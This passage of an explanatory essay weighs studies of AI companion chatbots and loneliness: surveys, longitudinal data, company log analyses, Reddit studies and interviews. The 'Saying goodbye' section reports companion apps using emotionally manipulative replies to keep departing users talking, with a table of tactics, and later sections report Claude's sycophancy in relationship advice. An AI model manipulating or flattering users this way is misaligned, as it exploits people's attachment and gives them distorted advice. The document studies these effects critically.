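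Most companion users in Elon's survey thought the chatbot did them good. After using it, 77% felt better at least sometimes, 16% felt worse at least sometimes, and only 7% said it ever made them feel lonely. The general public is more doubtful. More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). But many of them have never used a chatbot that way, and the users can't know how they would have felt without one. Several researchers have therefore measured users' well-being and looked for patterns.

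### Character.AI users with few friends

The best-known study of this kind appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Researchers at Stanford recruited 1,131 Character.AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 244 of them donated their complete chat transcripts. Participants answered questions about their well-being, their chatbot use, and how many friends and relatives they felt comfortable talking to about personal matters.

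Even within this group, it was hard to tell who was using a chatbot for company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that just under 12% chose companionship as their main reason, from a list that also included entertainment, productivity and curiosity. But slightly over 50% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. In the donated transcripts, users sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of sessions. Some people may have been embarrassed to choose companionship. Others may have started for entertainment and continued for company, and would have chosen both if they could.

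People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being on the whole. But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that shares its title with Elon's report, found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, particularly if they used them intensively or told them a lot about themselves. Intensive use also went with lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, most strongly if companionship was their main reason for using a chatbot.

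The newsletter article *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* gives −0.47 as the correlation between using a chatbot mainly for companionship and well-being. That is probably a mistake. Only 12% of participants chose companionship as their main reason, so a correlation that strong would require them to score about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else, an enormous gap. The figure more likely means that they scored about half a standard deviation lower. That is still a large difference, and it would be worrying if the chatbot had caused it.

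Diyi Yang, who leads the Stanford laboratory, says that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The researchers found that people who turned to chatbots for company were doing worse than other users. But they surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether those people had been doing better before they started.

### Who takes up a companion

People who use AI companions differ from people who don't in ways that affect how lonely they are. This is called self-selection, and it can make a helpful chatbot look harmful.

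Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 adults have recently lost a partner or a close friend. On a scale from 0 to 100, their loneliness averages 60, while everyone else's averages 30. Half of the bereaved people and a tenth of the others start using a chatbot, which makes each user 2 points less lonely. A survey of the town would then find that loneliness averages about 45 among users and 34 among non-users. Users would be 11 points lonelier even though the chatbot had reduced their loneliness.

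If the researcher had asked about bereavement, she could have compared bereaved users with bereaved non-users and found the 2-point benefit. Researchers do adjust for differences like this, but only for the ones they have measured. The Stanford team knew how many confidants people had, for example, but two women with one close friend each may feel very differently about having only one. If the one who minds looks for company on Character.AI and the other is content with a book, the chatbot user will be unhappier than the other woman because of what led her to the chatbot.

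Elon's results show some of this selection. Among companion users, 29% of those who scored low on sociability had used AI for company when they felt lonely, compared with 15% of those who scored high. Selection can also make a chatbot look better than it is, because a survey of current users would miss anyone who tried one for a week, felt worse and deleted it. It would also miss someone like the widower if a few weeks of talking about his brother gave him the courage to ring him and he no longer needed the app.

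### The same users a year later

The Stanford team and their colleagues (Zhang et al.) surveyed Character.AI users twice to learn more about what comes first. The first survey included 1,182 people who had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

About a quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using chatbots, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI companions are extremely hard to give up, although heavier users were more likely to have continued. Among the 331 people who were still chatting, the number who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people who start for fun seem to end up with something closer to a friend. People who had used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to use them more for companionship in the second, and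 to confide in them more.

People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for earlier well-being. How much people had used chatbots a year earlier predicted almost no additional difference (−0.03 SD, which could easily be chance). This could mean that a chatbot's effects depend on current use and fade when people stop. The results would also look like this if chatbots had no effect and people used them more when they were having a bad year.

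Zhang and colleagues think that displacement explains much of the link. They asked people how much time a day they had spent with others in person over the past week. They then estimated two associations:

- People whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others.
- People who spent 1 SD more time with others had about 0.14 SD higher well-being.

Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that could run through time with other people:

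−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024 SD

This effect is very small. The well-being score averaged answers to six statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", on a seven-point scale. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that 0.024 SD is about a thirtieth of a point, as if one person in five had answered one of the six questions one step lower. The average could hide a few people who lost most of their social life, but the study provides no direct evidence of such a group.

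The paper's summary goes further and describes the links between chatbot use and well-being as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The results don't support this. After allowing for time with others, an association of −0.06 SD remained between intensive use and well-being. This remainder wasn't statistically significant, but a non-significant estimate can still be larger than a significant one. By these estimates, displacement accounts for less than a third of the total association.

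### Which came first

Multiplying the two associations gives the effect of displacement only if chatbot use reduces time with people and that reduction lowers well-being. Zhang and colleagues can't establish that order, because they measured all three in the second survey. They hadn't asked about time with people in the first, so they don't know whether it had fallen for anyone.

The widower's case shows how easily cause and effect could be reversed. If he had taken part in a study like this, and the council had cut his carer's visits from an hour a day to 20 minutes shortly before the second survey, he could have become unhappier and talked to the chatbot more because he had nobody to talk to in the mornings. His answers would then show more chatbot use, less time with people and lower well-being, just as they would if the chatbot had displaced the carer.

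As in the MIT trial, something else could also have caused all three, such as a bout of depression that began after the first survey.

Companion use may still be displacing time with friends and family. In the French trial, people assigned to have a daily personal conversation with AI spent less time with both. Monthly surveys that began before people had used a companion could show whether they started chatting more before or after they started seeing less of their friends.

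### Most participants dropped out

The second survey also missed 63% of the original participants. About 60% of those missing had left Prolific altogether, so most of the loss had no obvious connection with chatbots. But compared with the original group, those who returned were more often single, had used chatbots less intensively and had been less happy in the first survey.

Average life satisfaction among Character.AI users was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 a year later, but some of that difference comes from a change in who answered. The first average includes hundreds of people who didn't take the second survey, and they had tended to be happier than those who did.

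Losing these people could also have distorted the link between chatbot use and well-being. If heavy users who were doing well were especially likely to leave, heavy use would look worse than it was among those who remained. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by using details such as age, chatbot use, well-being and past activity on Prolific to estimate each person's chance of returning, then adjusting the results accordingly. This was sensible, but it can't account for what happened after the first survey. For example, a man who found a job and a girlfriend in the meantime might have given up both paid surveys and Character.AI, and his later well-being would be missing from the data.

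### Loneliness and chatbot use

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, two of the psychologists behind the trial in which students texted strangers, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa* (Folk and Dunn, 2026). They did so four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The repeated surveys gave them more chances to see whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Because the participants weren't all companion users, the researchers could see people's social use of chatbots rise and fall.

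The researchers found some evidence that influence runs in both directions. When people made more social use of chatbots, they tended to become lonelier afterwards. People who felt less connected to others also tended to make more social use of chatbots later. This could create a vicious circle, in which lonely people turn to chatbots, become lonelier and turn to them more.

However, the evidence for the two directions of this cycle comes from different measures. Chatbot use predicted loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Disconnection predicted chatbot use on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict any later decline on that measure. Chatbots may affect a passing feeling of isolation without changing how connected people are. Or one of the results may be a fluke, which is more likely with a single question than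 with a long questionnaire.

Dunn calls it intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI and says, with suitable caution, that doing so can "potentially exacerbate" their loneliness. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction they had fixed in advance. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* also points out that the study was observational and relied on self-reports.

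Surveying the same people twice avoids some of the problems of a single survey. If a shy man is always lonelier than his neighbour, that needn't affect the results, because researchers can compare him with his own earlier answers. But changes during the year can still affect them. Suppose he and his girlfriend start arguing in March, he begins confiding in a chatbot in April, and she leaves him in June. Researchers would see chatbot use followed by loneliness, although the arguments led to both.

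### Benefits and weak links

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in *Psychology & Marketing* that links emotionally intelligent companions to better mental health but weaker offline relationships. Both links were stronger when people used augmented reality than when they only exchanged text. If this is right, researchers would need to ask both users and their friends to find both the benefit and the harm.

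*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, November 2026) analyzes answers from 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Three-quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Sahandi and Banks used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. They found five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who felt intimately bonded to it.

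People in the more bonded groups felt much closer to someone and much more cared for, but group membership was only weakly related to loneliness. The first result is partly true by definition, since someone who feels close to a chatbot will probably also say that the relationship provides closeness. The second is more informative, because the groups should have differed more if strong bonds with AI usually made people much lonelier or much less lonely. Self-selection could still hide an effect. If lonely people form stronger bonds and the bonds then make them less lonely, the two could nearly cancel out.

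People in this study could also be deeply attached to an AI without believing that it had feelings, which supports Hornsby's distinction between imagining a friendship and being deluded about one. People who felt close to an AI often valued its usefulness as well, so a survey that makes people choose between "tool" and "companion" may misdescribe many of them.

In another November study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) looked for problematic use, in which people struggle to control how much they use AI and it interferes with the rest of their lives. They followed up 114 Americans from a 2024 experiment. The original researchers had assigned some participants to use an assistant for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, on tasks such as talking through personal struggles, while others carried on as normal. A year later, the follow-up found no significant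 differences between the groups in loneliness, dependence or problematic use. With only 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, it could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

Problematic use was uncommon. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above 3. But people's motives in 2024 helped predict it. Those who had any inclination to use AI for company scored about half a point higher a year later than those who had none, and the same was true of those who used it to escape from their problems. What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about spreadsheets 20 times a day may have less trouble than someone who uses it twice a day to avoid his family.

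Loneliness before the experiment did not predict problematic use a year later (a correlation of 0.03), but participants who reported problematic use in 2025 tended to be lonelier at that point (0.29). This is weak evidence against the idea that lonely people drift into problematic use, though the study was too small to rule out a modest link. Older participants reported slightly more problematic use than younger ones, contrary to what most people would expect. However, only four participants were over 65, so it is too early to worry about elderly users such as widowers on this basis.

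## Chat records and company data

If a survey asked the widower how long he talks to his chatbot, he might guess too low, as people often do about their drinking. The company that runs the chatbot could look it up, because its logs record what he and the chatbot wrote and when. They record the same for millions of other people, including those who never answer surveys. Researchers with access to logs can therefore find behaviour that is too rare for a survey to pick up, or that users wouldn't notice or admit to.

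Chat logs record only what a user does in the app. If he chats from ten until midnight, the logs look the same whether he used to spend those hours watching television or talking to his brother on the phone. They also don't show how lonely he is unless he mentions it. Researchers can ask about both in a questionnaire, so the most informative studies combine questionnaires with logs, but few people outside the companies can do that.

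### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before late 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. It then ran the 28-day trial with MIT while analysing its own logs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the analysis, which covered more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, a language model read the conversations instead of a person. It answered up to 25 questions about each one, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. It started with five broad questions, including whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence, and went on to narrower questions only if it answered yes to a related broad one.

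The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion. Each day they added that day's 1,000 heaviest users of its Advanced Voice Mode to a group of "power users". They most closely examined the about 6,000 power users who chatted mostly in English.

Even among power users, emotional use was concentrated in a few people. For most of the 25 questions, the typical power user had almost no conversations where the answer was yes. Among the top tenth, yes answers were common, and for a few people they applied to more than half of their conversations. A trial with 981 participants might include hardly anyone like that.

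Phang and colleagues also collected 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. They could match about 400 of these to enough English conversations to compare people's answers with their chats. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend were more affectionate in their chats and sought support more often, so the automated labels seem to have some validity.

The researchers followed power users for up to three months. The emotional content of most users' chats held steady or fell, but it rose for a small group. This is evidence against the idea that heavy users generally grow dependent, at least over that period. The logs can't show whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the rise.

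On most questions about emotional content, the answer was yes 3 to 10 times as often for spoken conversations as for typed ones. But the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that people with voice had more emotional conversations. The difference in the logs probably arises because people who already want emotional conversations choose to speak.

### What 0.15% means

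In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company was looking for signs such as an exclusive attachment that came at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the rate hadn't changed, that would be about 1.35 million people:

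900,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,350,000

The true number could be quite different, because anything this rare is hard to count. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people in every million are unhealthily attached. A system that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else will flag about 1,800 people, or 0.18%, and more than half of those flagged will not be unhealthily attached.

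Automated systems also miss cases. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) tested how well language models detect relational risks in conversations with companions. One model found only 44% of the cases of emotional distress after a conflict, although all its flags were correct. With different instructions it found 78%, but 42% of its flags were wrong. These percentages are rough because, judging from the published rates, there were probably only about 18 such cases.

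OpenAI's estimate also covers a single week. If someone becomes very attached to ChatGPT for a month after a bereavement and then loses interest, only estimates made during that month would include them, so the number of people affected over a year is probably higher than the number in any one week.

### Support and company on Claude

*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), from Claude's maker Anthropic, counted conversations instead of people. It used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations for those in which someone had an emotional or psychological need. The definition covered interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. The tool found 131,484 such conversations (2.9% of the total). Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

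This can be consistent with the Elon survey, in which about 5% of American adults online had used AI for company when they were lonely, because a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. If 100 people each have 20 conversations a month, and five of them each have two for company, that is 5% of the people but only 0.5% of the conversations. People are also unlikely to seek romance from Claude, since Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual role-play. The analysis left out creative writing too, which could exclude someone who writes a new scene with the same imaginary girlfriend every night.

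People's messages became slightly more positive during these conversations. Anthropic found it reassuring that there were no clear negative spirals, but acknowledged that people may simply describe their problem first and discuss it more neutrally later. Their messages would then seem more positive even if they felt no better. The study also didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether people became dependent.

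More recent figures are higher, mainly because they count more kinds of conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, people asked what to do about a personal matter, including health, careers and money. About 12% of those conversations concerned relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. People challenged Claude's advice more often in relationship conversations, and Claude was more likely to be sycophantic when challenged.

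The newest figures come from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports that people seek life advice in 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems, which would be around 7% of all conversations. Asking a chatbot for advice, such as how to word a text to one's sister, isn't companionship, but it can still displace contact between people, as the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggested.

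### Who chooses what to publish

OpenAI regularly publishes data on what people use ChatGPT for. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. That category could include advice on plumbing as well as marriage problems, so it is much less informative than the leaked figure. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from two AI companies don't mention erotic conversations, although people clearly have them. The companies may have put them in a broader category.

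Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, says of the companies' data that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads. It pools 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people agreed to share. That is tiny compared with a company's records, and people may not share their most intimate conversations. Filtering can also shrink a good collection considerably. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users, but only 145 were left after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity.

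In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations, about 250,000 for each group. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. They received totals and descriptions of common patterns, but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could object on grounds such as privacy or accuracy, but it couldn't stop them from publishing embarrassing findings. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports an early result from the Oxford group, that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude's warmth may have cheered them up, or Claude may have been warmer to cheerful people.

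This arrangement makes errors hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in every one unless they let it answer "nothing notable". Claude's descriptions also tend to assume the worst, partly because its instructions favour naming harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Outsiders can't check that decision without reading the conversations.

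### Saying goodbye

Outsiders can still find out how a companion behaves by talking to it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps did when a user tried to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

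For each app, the researchers ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. The rate across all six apps was 31%.

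In a separate experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, the chatbot from the loneliness experiments, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the reply |
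|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |
| Suggesting it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Acting abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 |
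| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five replies kept people talking longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest increase as up to 14-fold, which makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages. People who received the hint stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after an ordinary goodbye. The hint worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond.

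People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had carried on after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it. For example, after the chatbot "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

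The participants were leaving only because the researchers had told them to. People who leave for their own reasons might be harder or easier to delay, depending on whether they have somewhere to be. One delay of a minute or two would hardly matter to the widower, but he could lose sleep if such delays restarted the conversation every night.

The audit is good evidence that these replies are common, but not that the companies planned them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, many of them created by users. A character in a melodramatic romance may well grab somebody's arm. Some of the milder replies are also things a friend might say. But Flourish shows that a company can make a companion that lets users leave.

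### The business of keeping people talking

Companies can profit when their apps delay a goodbye, even if nobody planned the delay. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed advertisements, which can earn more the longer people stay. Every app except Flourish sold premium extras. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same whether a customer chats for ten minutes a day or three hours, and longer chats cost it more to run. It mainly needs to keep its customers, although people who chat more may be less likely to cancel.

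Clingy companions could therefore lose customers. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary companion and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average answer was 74 when the companion had tried to restrain the user, 70 when it had acted abandoned, and 46 when it had replied neutrally. When it had hinted at something more to come, the average was 43, which wasn't significantly different from the neutral reply. If real customers react the same way, competition might get rid of companions that try to restrain users but not those that hint at something more to come, the tactic that kept people longest.

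OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't want users to become dependent. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and trained ChatGPT to encourage relationships with other people. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. In difficult test conversations, experts found that the updated model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics they judged, though, the experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

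One of OpenAI's examples shows why they might disagree. A user says that he likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it wants to add to the good things people give him, not replace them, and then asks what makes talking to it easier. The newsletter Platformer objected that this question keeps the conversation going by inviting a compliment. But a counsellor might ask the same question to learn what the user finds difficult about people. The reply would be easier to judge if we knew whether users who received it then called a friend or continued the chat.

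Anthropic responded to Claude's flattery by training newer models on made-up relationship problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the model before it. The tests were fairly demanding because they used real conversations in which earlier models had flattered people, but Anthropic chose the tests and Claude graded the answers. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

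### Reddit before and after Replika

Public posts are another record that outsiders can read without a company's permission. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of posts mentioning AI attachment or companionship in a large ChatGPT forum rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to 3.8% in April 2025. The increase may reflect more attachment, more willingness to talk about it, or both.

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 active Replika users from the year before each first mentioned the app with their posts from the year after. They also tracked similar people as a comparison group. For example, if signs of loneliness had risen from 4% to 7% of the users' posts and from 4% to 5% of the comparison group's (invented figures), the extra 2 percentage points might be an effect of Replika.

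Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts came to focus more on relationships, and contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. Like the repeated surveys of the same users, these posts are better evidence than a single survey.

The main problem is timing. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness or grief, or after a breakup. If the Reddit users did the same, the loss itself could have made their posts sadder, and their earlier posts would not have let the researchers match them with people about to suffer a similar loss. People who join a forum about companions may also start to write more about loneliness because other members do.

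Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, thinks that effortless support from a chatbot makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that "over time, people stop reaching out". This is close to what Turkle predicted. But Reddit posts can't show whether someone has stopped ringing their friends. Some of the people interviewed also used their companions to practise difficult conversations before having them with a real person.

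### Soulmates and coaches

A companion's role may affect how people come to depend on it. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion. They sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher, coach and guardian, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction.

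Romantic partners were often associated with using the chatbot to change one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Life disruption, meaning damage to relationships or personal goals, was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). Most people would probably expect a girlfriend to be more disruptive than a coach, so this is a reason not to worry only about romance.

But the researchers inferred these signs from what people wrote and didn't diagnose anyone. Some of the signs are weak evidence of addiction on their own. For example, people use chatbots to change their mood, but they use music, tea and phone calls for that too. The framework the researchers adapted includes tolerance, which means needing more and more of something to get the same effect, but they relabelled it "attachment to chatbot". Someone can be attached to a companion for years without needing longer conversations.

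The choice of posts could also exaggerate the harms. Character.AI's forum was so large that Agarwal and colleagues sampled only its more popular posts, and a story about a ruined relationship may attract more votes than one about a pleasant chat before bed. The result for coaches could also reflect problems that began before people used the chatbot. People whose marriages and jobs are already in trouble have more reason than most to look for a coach, and they may describe the trouble and the chatbot in the same post.

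## Users' own accounts, and what happens when a companion changes

Interviewers can ask users what they were looking for when they first opened the app and what they think they have found there since, neither of which chat logs show. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults, mostly in China and the United States, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI.

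### How the bonds begin

Sixteen of the 17 users started out of curiosity about the technology or about what they had seen others do with it on social media. Only one had set out to date an AI. One woman asked ChatGPT for workout advice, then talked to it about her unhappy marriage, and eventually ordered custom rings and held a wedding with it. Another had wanted help with research for a legal case.

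These accounts are people's memories of how they began using a chatbot, and it is easier to tell a researcher "I was curious" than "I was lonely", though both can be true. The widower might say that he first tried a chatbot to settle an argument about a football match, and leave out that it was the week after his wife's funeral.

The people who agree to such interviews are also unusual. Ma and colleagues recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese social network RedNote, where people already discuss their AI partners. Some potential participants asked their AI partner whether to take part, and several declined as a result. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) recruited in similar places for its study of 16 people who had an AI partner between the ages of 18 and 25. Both studies may therefore have missed people who keep such relationships entirely to themselves.

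### What people say they get

Participants mostly described small kindnesses. After one woman had a nightmare, her AI partner told her to buy a night light and to message him before she went to sleep, which she found very touching. For *Beyond Human Bonds*, Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Replika users, who described their companions as supportive and nonjudgmental. They knew Replika forgot things, but this didn't hinder the relationship much.

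The Replika users also got comfort without expecting to give any in return. This is in some tension with Li's explanation that students who texted a chatbot stayed lonely because they had nobody to look after. Perhaps people who stay with Replika don't miss being needed, or already have enough people who need them. The students hadn't chosen a chatbot, so more of them may have missed being needed. Twelve interviews can show that some users are content with this arrangement, but not how common such users are.

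Five of Ma and colleagues' participants also had a human partner. The woman with the rings is afraid to wear them when her husband is at home. A truck driver spent Valentine's Day stargazing with his AI girlfriend, with his phone connected to a telescope so that she could "see" through it. By his account, his human girlfriend was jealous, and after many conversations they agreed that he would stop buying the AI presents and taking it on dates.

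### An AI-partner forum in numbers

A forum can provide many more accounts than interviews can. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts from the Reddit community of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members. They used a language model to answer questions about each post, such as how the relationship had started.

| What the post described | Share of all posts |
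|---|---|
| A relationship that began unintentionally | 10.2% |
| A relationship that the person had sought | 6.5% |
| A clear benefit to the person's life overall | 25.4% |
| Clear harm overall | 3.0% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% |

83% of the posts didn't say how the relationship began, and about four in ten of the rest described seeking one, which weakens Pataranutaporn and colleagues' conclusion that AI companionship rarely begins intentionally. The table's percentages are of posts, not members, so they don't show that a quarter of members benefited or that a tenth were dependent. Only about 31% of posts had enough information for the model to judge the overall effect on someone's life, and more than four in five of those described a benefit.

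That proportion is high, but the forum is a poor place to look for regret because it exists to support people with AI partners, and the researchers could collect only its most popular posts. Someone who decides the relationship was a mistake will probably leave rather than write a post that hundreds of members like. The finding that 71% of posts mentioned no harm calls for similar caution, since someone posting a picture of herself with her AI boyfriend has no reason to mention any harm. The often-repeated figure that 72% of users are single also includes everyone who didn't mention a partner.

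The labels are rough. When the researchers gave the same task to a second language model, the two models agreed on only about half of the labels that either had applied, on questions that allowed several answers. Counting posts can also mislead because it mixes personal accounts with general discussion. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, found that only 45% of 5,504 posts from eight companion forums concerned the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, even though Fabes had chosen search terms likely to find such posts. About two-thirds of the posts about people's own chatbots contained emotional language, compared with 15% of those about chatbots in general, so combining the two makes users seem less emotional than they are.

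The posts are more useful as descriptions of what is possible. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting because she was always looking for hidden insults, and that her companion gave her energy to talk more to her human friends. Another compared human partners to a gas station hot dog found on the ground. Sotala predicted that comfort makes people more ready for company, which seems right about the first member and wrong about the second.

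### Replika's change in February 2023

People can rarely say how much they would mind losing something until they lose it. Companies have unintentionally tested this by changing or withdrawing companions that people were attached to. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because a change outside users' control affects many of them at once.

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, in which the user and companion take turns describing sexual acts. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about minors, but adults in other countries also lost the feature without warning. Travis Butterworth, who owned a leather shop in Denver and thought of his Replika as his wife, called her "a shell of her former self". The philosopher Kathleen Stock, who tried the app for a column in UnHerd, had little sympathy for the product. Within five minutes her Replika was offering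 selfies for a price. If that was typical, the company had encouraged the kind of bond it then cut short. It later restored the feature.

De Freitas and colleagues studied posts on Replika's Reddit forum in the 30 days before and after the change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. Users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

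Comparing the same forum before and after can't separate a change in how people felt from a change in who was posting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If an unpopular update brings 40 more complaints and everything else stays the same, 53 of the 140 posts will be negative, or 38%. The complaints would still be real, but the typical member might feel no worse than before. Some of the anger may also have come from customers who had paid for a feature and lost it. But that can't explain why people wrote about a companion who had died or turned into a stranger, since customers seldom write that way about software such as a word processor when it gets worse.

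### GPT-4o

De Freitas and colleagues also studied a second change, in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the warmer and more flattering model that many people had been talking to. The company brought GPT-4o back after widespread protest. In the ChatGPT forums, the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33%, a smaller increase than for Replika. About 15% of the posts expressing attachment-related loss mentioned mental health.

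The reaction may have been smaller because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, and because most people in a ChatGPT forum aren't there to discuss a partner. Love also wasn't the only reason people protested. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the #Keep4o campaign, which found that supporters relied on the model for practical purposes as well as being attached to it. A novelist who liked the model's prose, for example, could have joined the protest without grieving.

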